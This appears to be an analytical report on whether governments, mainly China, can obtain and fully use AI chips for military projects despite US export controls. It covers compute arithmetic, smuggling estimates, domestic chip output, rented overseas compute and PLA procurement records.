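# Can governments make full use of costly AI chips for secret military projects?

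## What does the claim say, and what would make it true?

Modern artificial intelligence runs on specialized processors called AI accelerators or AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100 and Huawei's Ascend series. The chips are expensive and scarce, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. The United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022 and has tightened and loosened the rules several times, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI hardware. A common view is that such restrictions make little difference because a rich and determined state will get full value out of whatever AI chips it holds, including for secret military projects.

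The intuition behind the claim is mostly that nobody would spend billions of dollars on chips and then leave them idle. An H100 cost $34,000 at its release in 2022, and a leading AI project needs tens or hundreds of thousands of such chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts the hardware cost of Colossus, the largest system known in March 2025, at $7 billion. Colossus belonged to Elon Musk's company xAI, held 200,000 chips and needed about 300 megawatts of power, as much as 250,000 households use. A state can also direct engineers, land and electricity to a project, and it does not need to earn a profit.

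States have spent far more on projects they badly wanted. In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) calculated what the United States could buy if it spent the same share of GDP as it did on earlier national projects. The Manhattan Project took 0.4 percent of GDP at its peak, equal to about $122 billion a year today, and Apollo took 0.8 percent, or about $244 billion. Three years at the Apollo rate would pay for a training run thousands of times larger than the one behind GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. The $3.4 billion in chips for a cluster of 100,000 H100s would take less than 3 percent of one year's spending at the Manhattan Project's peak rate.

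The motive seems strong too. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that independent entrepreneurs did most of the smuggling of AI chips into China at the time (CNAS, 2023). It expected larger and more organized efforts as powerful AI became a higher priority for the Chinese state, industry and military, and drew an analogy with the nuclear programs of Iran and North Korea.

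This is good evidence about what a state would want and could afford, but weaker evidence about what a state under restrictions can do. Berg and Ho were describing a country that can buy Nvidia's chips freely, and even then they set aside the difficulty of obtaining them all. They also warned that very large training runs need smaller trial runs first, and that spending more may not speed these up. The phrase "the state's chips" is also ambiguous. In the dataset of Pilz and colleagues, companies' share of AI supercomputing performance rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025, so most of the chips inside a country's borders probably don't belong to the government.

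### What the chips do

An accelerator performs huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. Each one is a FLOP (floating-point operation), and a chip's peak speed is the most FLOP it can perform per second, written FLOP/s. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 (a million billion) FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format common in AI training. "Compute" is shorthand for computing power, measured as either a total (FLOP) or a speed (FLOP/s).

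Large models need more than one chip, so operators link thousands of accelerators over a fast network into a cluster that can work on a single job. To train a model, the cluster processes an enormous amount of data and adjusts the model's numerical parameters, typically for weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or analyze an image, and a popular model may need many copies running at once.

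A chip's peak speed alone is a poor guide to how well it will handle training or inference. In training, each chip in a cluster processes a share of the data, then all the chips exchange results before any can begin the next step, so a slow network leaves thousands of expensive processors idle. In inference, the chip must reread the model's parameters from memory for each fragment of text it produces, and Epoch AI notes that memory speed is often more of a limit than arithmetic speed. This is why the most advanced accelerators use high-bandwidth memory, a fast and expensive type that only three companies make in quantity.

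A chip's peak speed can differ greatly from its usable capacity. Epoch AI's index of inference capacity accounts for memory and the links between chips. On that index, one GB300, a recent Nvidia chip, has eight times the capacity of the older H200, according to the Russian-language news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The GB300's lead in peak speed is much smaller. Even this index can overstate performance. When Epoch AI checked it against a real model, the Chinese system Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half the calculated throughput.

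Analysts usually add up different chips in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calculates these by dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. It also warns that FLOP/s are an incomplete measure. Two stocks of chips with the same number of H100-equivalents may therefore differ a good deal in what they can do.

### The rules a state might face

Compute controls are rules meant to limit who gets AI chips or what they use them for. Governments are interested in them because chips are easier to police than the other ingredients of AI. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) note that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, while a chip is a physical object that a seller can withhold. Large-scale AI work is also easier to detect because it tends to need thousands of chips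 in a big data center with a large power supply.

The controls come in several kinds:

- Export bans forbid the sale or rental of certain chips to a country, or require a license for it.
- Performance caps let weaker chips through and stop those above a set speed, and Sastry and colleagues also discuss capping the links between chips so that buyers cannot join too many into one cluster.
- Bans on military users allow sales to ordinary customers on condition that the chips stay away from the armed forces and their suppliers, a condition that the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) judges very hard to verify inside China.
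- On-chip limits are features of the chip itself that report its location, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes for catching diversion (the movement of chips to a forbidden owner, place or use), or that make it depend on a renewable license to keep working.
- Inspected international agreements bind several states to common rules and add verification, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) defines as "checking that all parties follow agreed-on rules".

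Export bans and military-user bans are in force today, while on-chip licensing limits and agreements with inspections are mostly proposals. The phrase "whatever the restrictions" covers all of these, but a state's success in coping with a sales ban doesn't show that it could cope with inspectors.

### Four claims in one

The common view packs together four statements that need separate evidence:

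1. The state gets the chips, by buying, making, renting or smuggling them.
2. It runs them well, so that most are working and the work is useful.
3. It gives them to the military, or to companies doing military work.
4. It keeps the project's existence, size or purpose hidden from other states.

Any of these can hold while another fails. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. If so, restricted chips do arrive in bulk, but the estimate doesn't show who runs them, how well, or for what. Epoch AI also notes that chips sit unused in warehouses where the grid cannot power them.

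Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a data center in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents of Huawei's own chips, 170 megawatts of power for its computers and a capital cost of $6.4 billion. A Chinese company has obtained these chips and switched them on, but it has not hidden them. Epoch AI estimated the site's capacity from satellite images, company disclosures and what it knows of chip supply. We also can't tell from the site's existence whether the Chinese military uses any of it.

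The four statements are probably not independent. The wealth and engineering skill that help a state get chips also help it run them, which raises the chance that all four statements are true. Secrecy lowers it, since a project that has to stay small, scattered or quiet is harder to run well. Confidence in each statement can still leave a good deal of doubt about the whole claim. If the four were independent and each had an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be about 41 percent.

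### Counting useful compute

The second statement, about running the chips well, needs a measure. This one will serve throughout:

**useful compute = chips × in-service share × utilization × peak speed per chip × time**

The in-service share is the fraction of the chips held that are installed, working and assigned to a job. Chips that are in crates, awaiting repair or in a hall without electricity lower it. Utilization is the fraction of the working chips' peak speed that is achieved on useful calculation. Slow memory, slow networks and inefficient software lower it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use much the same arithmetic in reverse to estimate a model's cost from its known training compute.

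Suppose a state holds 100,000 H100s, roughly half the size of Colossus in March 2025. The hardware would cost perhaps $3.5 billion and need about 150 megawatts. Suppose also that 90 percent of the chips are in service, utilization is 35 percent, and the training run lasts 90 days. That is about as long as GPT-4's training took; *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee 2025) uses an estimate of 90 to 100 days.

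| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in service | 100,000 × 0.90 | 90,000 |
| Equivalent chips at full peak speed | 90,000 × 0.35 | 31,500 |
| Useful speed | 31,500 × 10^15 FLOP/s | 3.15 × 10^19 FLOP/s |
| Useful compute in 90 days | 3.15 × 10^19 × 7.8 million seconds | about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP |

The compute in the example is more than eleven times the 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates GPT-4 took to train. It also exceeds the 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP that Epoch AI speculatively assigns to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, from 2025. It is about half that of the largest training run in Epoch AI's 2026 summary of its findings, xAI's Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

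Larger runs than the largest known one may exist, because companies now disclose little. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). A Blackwell chip has about two and a half times the peak speed of an H100. With the same shares and the same 90 days, that cluster would yield around 6 × 10^26 FLOP, although OpenAI has not published the real figure. So 100,000 H100s could train a model on the scale of the leading ones of 2025, but it would be fairly small by the standards of the leading laboratories in late 2026. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that pace a run half the size of the record would be a tenth of the record a year later.

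The example also assumes, generously, that every working chip goes to one training run. Denain and Wu found that final training runs took only 9.6 percent of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3 and 22.6 percent at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over roughly the following year. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and similar work. The example cluster would produce about 10^27 FLOP if it ran for a whole year, so a final run that got an eighth of that time would use about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. A state that can copy published methods may need fewer experiments, but Denain and Wu had only three companies to compare and found the evidence for this inconclusive.

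Using the formula also requires deciding what "full value" means. If all 100,000 chips ran at peak speed for 90 days, they would perform about 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP, more than three times the figure in the example. Nobody training a large model gets near that. Denain and Wu assume at most 35 percent of peak speed when they estimate the main training runs of Chinese developers, though they set their range lower than usual because the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, has the same peak speed but slower memory and links. It would be unreasonable to hold a government to peak speed, and the sensible standard is what a leading commercial operator would get from the same chips.

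Because the terms multiply, modest shortfalls compound quickly. With 60 percent of the chips in service and 20 percent utilization, the same 100,000 H100s would yield about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, well under half of the first result. Neither shortfall would necessarily look like a serious failure to people inside the project.

The formula doesn't account for who uses the compute. If the military received a tenth of the chips in the example, it would have about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, slightly more than training GPT-4 took. Whether that is enough depends on what the military wants. Sastry and colleagues caution that controls on compute are a poor tool against small, specialized military systems, which may need far less compute than a frontier model. A state could therefore fall far short of full value from its chips and still get the particular weapon or intelligence tool it wanted.

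## How many restricted chips can a state get?

China is the best case to study because it is the main target of US chip controls, several research groups have tried to count its AI chips, and Chinese buyers have used every route open to a state under restrictions. They import chips legally, smuggle them in, buy domestic ones and rent foreign chips located in other countries. The legal status of these routes has changed several times, so this section starts with the rules.

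### US rules as of December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, first restricted advanced AI chips in October 2022. It set limits on the chips' arithmetic speed and on the speed of the links between them. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links, and Chinese companies bought them legally for a year. BIS restricted those too in October 2023. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was far slower at arithmetic but had fast memory. The US government began requiring a license for it in April 2025 and lifted the restriction in July. Epoch AI notes that China then restricted H20 imports itself.

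Nvidia still may not sell its Blackwell chips to Chinese customers. Since January 2026, BIS has judged applications to export the older H200, which matches the H100 in peak speed and has better memory, case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists the conditions. The combined performance of the exported chips may not exceed half of what goes to US customers. The exporter must confirm that no chips will go to restricted military or intelligence users and describe how the buyer will stop such users from reaching the chips remotely.

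A Chinese company can't avoid the rules by taking delivery through a foreign subsidiary. BIS has required licenses for such sales since November 2023, and it confirmed in May 2026 that the requirement still applies wherever the subsidiary operates, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

Until recently, a Chinese company that could not buy a Blackwell chip could still rent time on one from a data center in Malaysia. A BIS rule meant to stop this took effect on November 19, 2026. Suppliers of advanced chips now need a license if they know that a data center will use the chips to provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips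 Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s. That limit applies to one site or to several that share work over a network. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS also began requiring licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for qualifying American companies.

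The new rule's legal basis is contested. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not an export. BIS now says its 2023 rules already covered rentals, which National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) predicts will surprise many companies in the region. BIS had also backed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it explicit power over cloud access, so it is reasonable to ask why it wanted the bill if it already had that power.

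The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party has urged Congress to pass that bill along with two others. The AI OVERWATCH Act would require a license for every advanced AI chip bound for a country of concern, and the SCALE Act would tie export limits to what China can make itself. Any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

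### Legal imports

ChinaTalk estimates that China has legally bought about 460,000 H100-equivalents of foreign AI chips, with a 90 percent range of 395,000 to 570,000. This is the most reliable number in this section because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue.

Nearly half of the legal total comes from the H20. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because the measure reflects just arithmetic speed. According to ChinaTalk, the H20 is arguably better than an H100 at inference (running finished models), so the legal total understates these chips' capacity for inference and is a better guide to their capacity for training.

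H200s could roughly double the total. The Chinese government has approved purchases by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and the House committee cites reports that more than 400,000 chips could reach China's leading AI companies. That figure is hard to reconcile with the reported license limit of 75,000 chips per customer (King 2026, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*), under which 400,000 chips would need at least six buyers. ChinaTalk left the H200 orders out of its count because nobody had confirmed them.

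China's own government also limits how many American chips the country gets. It turned away H20s that the United States was willing to sell, and the House committee describes a policy of steering low-end work toward domestic chips while using H200s for the most advanced models. A state that wanted as much compute as possible this year would presumably have taken both H20s and H200s.

### Estimating the smuggled chips

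Nobody keeps records of smuggled chips, so Epoch AI estimated the number in two ways that ought to agree. A smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain somewhere outside China, and then somebody has to pass it on to a user inside China. Epoch AI modeled each stage and ran both models many times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges (Monte Carlo simulation).

The first model starts from public allegations. Epoch AI collected twelve cases from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025, totaling about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. For the second adjustment, it assumed a detection rate (the share of smuggling that comes to light) with a median of 25 percent and a 90 percent range of 10 to 80 percent,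 although a note in the same report gives the upper end as 60 percent. Its median estimate was about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

The second model starts from the market inside China. Selling restricted chips isn't illegal there, so vendors advertise and journalists can count them. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops a month later. Epoch AI multiplied an estimated 38 to 150 vendors in 2024 by 204 to 12,000 chips per vendor per year. The middle of each range gives about 75 vendors selling 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips a year, but a few very large vendors could push the total much higher. Epoch AI then allowed for buyers who arrange their own imports, assuming that vendors and brokers handle about 82 percent of the trade. The model's median estimate was about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

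Epoch AI combined the two results, giving more weight to the first, and estimated that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of the compute inside China and 3 percent of the world's, or about as much as xAI owned at the time. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's compute.

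### Why the range is so wide

Most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate. Judging from the first model's median, about 130,000 H100-equivalents of the alleged total seem to remain after Epoch AI's discounts. The true total is then about 160,000 if journalists and prosecutors have found 80 percent of the smuggling, and 1.3 million if they have found 10 percent. Epoch AI chose its median detection rate partly by analogy with tax evasion, where the rate is about 25 percent, and corporate fraud, where it is about 33 percent. It also reasoned that catching a repeat offender exposes earlier shipments. These are sensible guesses, but there is no direct evidence on how much chip smuggling goes unnoticed.

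Two of the twelve known cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for almost nine-tenths of the alleged H100-equivalents. Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could locate only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI counted the 50,000 missing chips as possibly diverted, though its range for the number diverted goes down to zero. Megaspeed has said there is no evidence that it shipped chips to China, and in November 2026 it said it had hired a law firm to do a full count, according to AP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns*. No charges were public as of December 1, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

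Epoch AI calls it "almost certain" that the true total exceeds 300,000 H100-equivalents, which seems a little strong. If the missing Megaspeed chips are accounted for and only half of the Supermicro servers reached China, the known cases would come to about 100,000 H100-equivalents. The total would then exceed 300,000 only if fewer than a third of smuggled chips had been detected. That is quite likely, but it is still an assumption about undetected smuggling.

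Two earlier estimates came out lower, though well within Epoch AI's range. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of CNAS estimated that smugglers brought in about 140,000 chips in 2024. ChinaTalk used that figure for 2024 and ran its own simulation for 2025. In H100-equivalents, with 90 percent ranges:

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS (converted by Epoch AI) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
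| ChinaTalk | 140,000 (from CNAS) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The estimates differ mostly because they assume different mixes of smuggled chips. CNAS assumed about a third of the 2024 chips were older A100s, so Epoch AI converts CNAS's 140,000 chips to 103,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk counted each chip as one H100. For 2025, Epoch AI assumed about half of the chips were the much faster Blackwells, while ChinaTalk assumed a larger share of H100s.

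The agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took its ranges for vendors and sales largely from CNAS, so an error in the CNAS figures would affect all three. ChinaTalk's 2025 figure also rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when one new case became public.

### The Supermicro case

That case is also the largest on Epoch AI's list. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three people with conspiring to send servers containing restricted Nvidia chips to China, according to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. They were a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a manager in its Taiwan office and a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun. Prosecutors say a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers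 in 2024 and 2025. They say at least $510 million worth went on to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*.

Only part of this has been proved. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States, and to obstructing justice (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). His sentencing is due in September 2027. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and the court moved his trial to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). The manager is a fugitive. Supermicro is not a defendant, and it said in August, after an independent review, that its current senior management had not known of the alleged scheme (UA.News, *Super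 Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*).

Sun's plea establishes that he took part in a conspiracy, but the dollar amounts are still allegations. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China. It takes the lower figure from the indictment, in which prosecutors allege that most of the servers the company ordered went there.

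Prosecutors also say in the indictment that the buyer lacked the capacity to house or run so many servers, which could have raised suspicion much earlier. Epoch AI estimates that the buyer purchased about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) describes a Malaysian data center with 584,000 H100-equivalents and 473 megawatts of power for its computers. At the same ratio, the Supermicro buyer would have needed about 115 megawatts. A company can't quickly set up a site with that much power, and chips lose value fast while they wait for one, so a buyer with nowhere to put its servers is probably buying for someone else.

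This warning sign is useful but can mislead, because new cloud companies routinely order chips before their buildings are finished. According to the House committee, a company called Aolani Cloud was reported to be deploying about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia for ByteDance, in a project worth more than $2.5 billion, about 25 times the value of all the hardware Aolani previously had. By size alone, the deal looks as suspicious as the Supermicro purchases, but it was a rental arrangement, and the committee cites it as an example of what the rules then allowed. To tell the two apart, an inspector would have to check whether a data center of the right size exists or is under construction.

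### Chips made in China

China's own industry has supplied more compute than either legal imports or smuggling. ChinaTalk estimates the domestic total at about 904,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of this, with about 600,000 Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the stronger 910C. Alibaba's and Baidu's chip units, Cambricon, Hygon and several smaller companies make up the rest. ChinaTalk is unsure whether these chips deliver their advertised speed.

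Silicon made in Taiwan could account for much of Huawei's output so far. In October 2024, researchers discovered that TSMC had manufactured a key component of the Ascend 910B, even though US rules forbade it to supply Huawei. According to the House committee, TSMC had made nearly three million of these components for a Chinese design company called Sophgo, which passed them on to Huawei. A 910C contains two of them, so the 1.25 million Ascend chips in ChinaTalk's count would need about 1.9 million. Huawei can't count on getting more components from TSMC this way.

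Future output depends on what Chinese factories can make themselves, and they face two obstacles. The first is making the processor. China has no access to the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, because the Dutch government has blocked their export since 2019, and the House committee says that China still cannot make 5-nanometer chips at scale. It can make older 7-nanometer chips, and it is expanding its capacity. Chinese chipmakers spent $38 billion on foreign equipment in 2024, and Reuters reported that one of them is preparing a new 7-nanometer line in Shanghai.

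The second obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, which may limit China more than the first. Manufacturers have to package stacks of this memory alongside the processor to finish a chip. China's main memory maker, CXMT, has not reached mass production of it, which leaves the country with "virtually no domestic supply", according to the committee. The three foreign suppliers have also warned that demand in 2026 exceeds what they can make. Until China can get more of this memory, extra processor factories would add few finished chips.

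US officials estimated that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. If all of them were 910Cs, they would equal about 150,000 H100s, a third of what Epoch AI estimates was smuggled into China that year. The officials' estimate is hard to reconcile with ChinaTalk's count of 650,000 910Cs since early 2024. The components from TSMC may explain part of the difference, but the officials' estimate may also have been too low.

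Few other states could do even this much. Iran and North Korea are on the same list of embargoed countries but have no comparable chip industry, so they would have to depend on smuggling and renting chips.

### Rented chips abroad

Rented compute is the hardest source to measure and probably the largest. ChinaTalk's simulation gave a median of about 1 million H100-equivalents and a 90 percent range of 600,000 to 1.8 million.

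King's range is much wider, at 670,000 to 9 million, because its two ends measure different things. The upper end is everything Chinese companies could conceivably rent. She started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 through 2025 and removed sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services, which left 16 million. Subtracting what the leading American laboratories use left 11 million, and further cuts brought it down to 9 million. Customers all over the world share that capacity, so Chinese companies can't be using all of it. The lower end comes from rentals that journalists and companies have reported. King thinks the true figure is probably near the low end if those reports are accurate. Cloud providers don't publish the number, and she knows of none that gives it to the US government.

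The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwell chips. That is about 37,500 H100-equivalents, or 50 times the threshold in the November rule. Carnegie also found that Chinese customers had reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity on five- to seven-year contracts.

The delay in sending signals between China and a distant data center seems unlikely to stop Chinese companies from using rented chips for large training runs, though ChinaTalk suspects it would. The chips in a training run exchange results with each other inside the data center, and the engineers in China only need to send in data and instructions and collect the finished model. Carnegie and the House committee both cite reports that Alibaba has trained its latest models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Chinese restrictions on sending user data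 abroad are probably a bigger obstacle, as a reader commented on ChinaTalk's article.

A government has less control over rented chips than over chips on its own soil. The provider can see who the customer is and can cut off access, and since November the United States has been able to demand that it do so or lose its supply of chips. If BIS enforces the rule and refuses most licenses, the largest part of China's compute could shrink considerably in 2027. It is too early to know whether BIS will do either.

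### China's total

These are ChinaTalk's figures for each source, in H100-equivalents:

| Source | Median | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

With Epoch AI's higher smuggling estimate, the total would be about 3 million. The count includes chips that have since burned out and leaves out any H200s that have arrived in 2026.

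There are two rough checks on ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents. First, another ChinaTalk author estimated how much compute China would need to train its models and serve its users, and also got 2.8 million. The two didn't compare numbers until they had finished, but the second author called his approach less precise and full of guesswork, so the exact match is partly luck. Second, according to a Chinese government speech that a reader cited under ChinaTalk's article, the country's AI compute reached 1.59 million petaFLOP/s by the end of 2025. If that refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it is about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, a little below the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk's figures imply for chips inside China.

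ChinaTalk calculated China's share of the world's compute by dividing China's total by 20 million H100-equivalents. King describes that figure as covering chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, so it is fairer to add China's own chips, for a world total of about 21 million. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, Google alone had almost 4 million H100-equivalents of its own custom chips. That is more than China had from all sources. China's share has probably fallen since, as King projects that in 2026 China will own less than 5 percent as much compute as the United States.

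The best estimate for the end of 2025 is therefore about 3 million H100-equivalents, roughly a seventh of the world's AI compute. About 2 million of these, or a tenth of the world's total, were physically in China.

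## Do militaries get these chips, and how much compute do they need?

There are roughly 2 million H100-equivalents in China, but nobody has published how many its military uses. Nearly all the public evidence comes from procurement notices. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, advertises many purchases online to attract bidders, and several research groups have collected thousands of these notices. The notices are good evidence of what military units want, but much weaker evidence of what they own.

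### What military buyers have asked for

The largest collection of requests for chips comes from WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses. Its *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) draws on over 3,800 procurement records from China's military and government, dated 2019 to 2025. More than 540 records name a specific accelerator. Nvidia's A100 appears in 177, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17.

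These counts should be read with care because they mix requests from before and after the controls covered the A100 and A800. Requests for the H100 are clearer evidence of intent to evade the controls, since Nvidia had barely started shipping that chip when the first controls began.

Nearly every branch of China's military asked for chips. The biggest buyer of American AI technology was the Cyberspace Force, which handles cyberwarfare and reconnaissance, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026). Other requests came from units that simulate nuclear explosions and plan war games. In January 2024, a Beijing cyber unit sought four A100 servers capable of running hashcat, a password-cracking program. Another cyber unit bought A100s and A800s in 2023, along with security equipment from American companies such as Cisco and Palo Alto Networks.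 WireScreen thinks that unit was probably building a network for practicing attacks.

The controls made buying harder. The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, a military research institute that works on supercomputers, failed to complete some purchases of American chips and had to advertise them again in a different form. John Costello, who wrote the WireScreen report, told The New York Times that the military took about a year to adapt. Units lowered their technical requirements and bought through new intermediaries, including shell companies. Some asked for Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands, so that the purchase would look domestic. One signals intelligence unit in Nanjing included four Nvidia workstations in a contract to build a facility, according to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*.

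Some units rent chips instead of buying them. The Joint Logistics Support Force awarded Paratera, a commercial computing provider, a contract worth 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million) for chip time. The chips stay in Paratera's data center and the military sends its jobs there, so there is no shipment to stop at a border.

Universities with military ties also buy chips. C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, examined contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. It reports in *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips for $1.7 million. This is weaker evidence of military use than WireScreen's, because the stated purposes in C4ADS's examples include medical AI and facial recognition for a "smart classroom", and one buyer has only an indirect link to the defense industry.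 But a university can state a civilian purpose and also do military work.

Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an is a more telling case. It does research on military aircraft and missiles and has been on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist, since 2001. *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (AsiaOne, 2026) is based on a Reuters review of 26 Chinese procurement and corporate records from 2026, many of them the university's. The university's management school bought two H200s in October for 874,700 yuan (about $131,000). Its cybersecurity school had bought another two in September, according to CNA's *Chinese university bought advanced Nvidia chips despite US curbs*.

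The cybersecurity school also signed two seven-month rental contracts in January, each for access to servers with eight H200s. It wanted them for fine-tuning (adapting a finished model with a little extra training) and reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results). Each contract cost about 441,000 yuan, or $66,000. If that covered one server running around the clock, the price was about $1.60 per chip-hour. At that rate, the university could rent eight H200s for seven months for half of what it paid to buy two, and the Paratera contract would cover about 200 H200s for a year.

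Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have studied a broader set of military requests, for software as well as chips. In May 2025, for example, a PLA laboratory requested sixteen H100s to help model how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors, using language models with 70 billion and 32 billion parameters. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes this as one of hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026.

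They also found that the PLA wants to use commercial Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's, which anyone can download. In August 2025, one unit asked for a DeepSeek-based system to translate documents, extract information, analyze flight paths and compare images. Others wanted DeepSeek to help command groups of drones or to run "intelligent penetration" in a cyber training system. Over roughly six months of 2025, the PLA's procurement site carried dozens of notices asking for tools based on DeepSeek, according to Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*. The site posts about 25,000 notices a day, so these were a tiny share of the total.

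### What the notices leave out

WireScreen's records include requests for chips and some suppliers' agreements to deliver them, but none documents a delivery. Costello's claim to The New York Times that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military is therefore too strong. Some chips very probably arrived, because suppliers kept bidding for years and the US government sanctioned one winning bidder, Sitonholy, in 2024 for acquiring American goods to support the PLA's modernization. But some purchases failed, including some by the Jiangnan Institute, and nobody has published the share that did.

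The quantities are also small. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) reviews a large part of a set of more than 9,000 AI-related PLA requests from 2023 and 2024. Most had modest budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests experiments and prototypes, and none was for a major weapons system. The Wire China reviewed 23 Chinese companies that Nvidia lists as partners and that had won bids from blacklisted or military-linked buyers. The average contract was worth about $250,000, enough for seven H100s at their 2022 price, without servers. Not all of those contracts involved Nvidia products.

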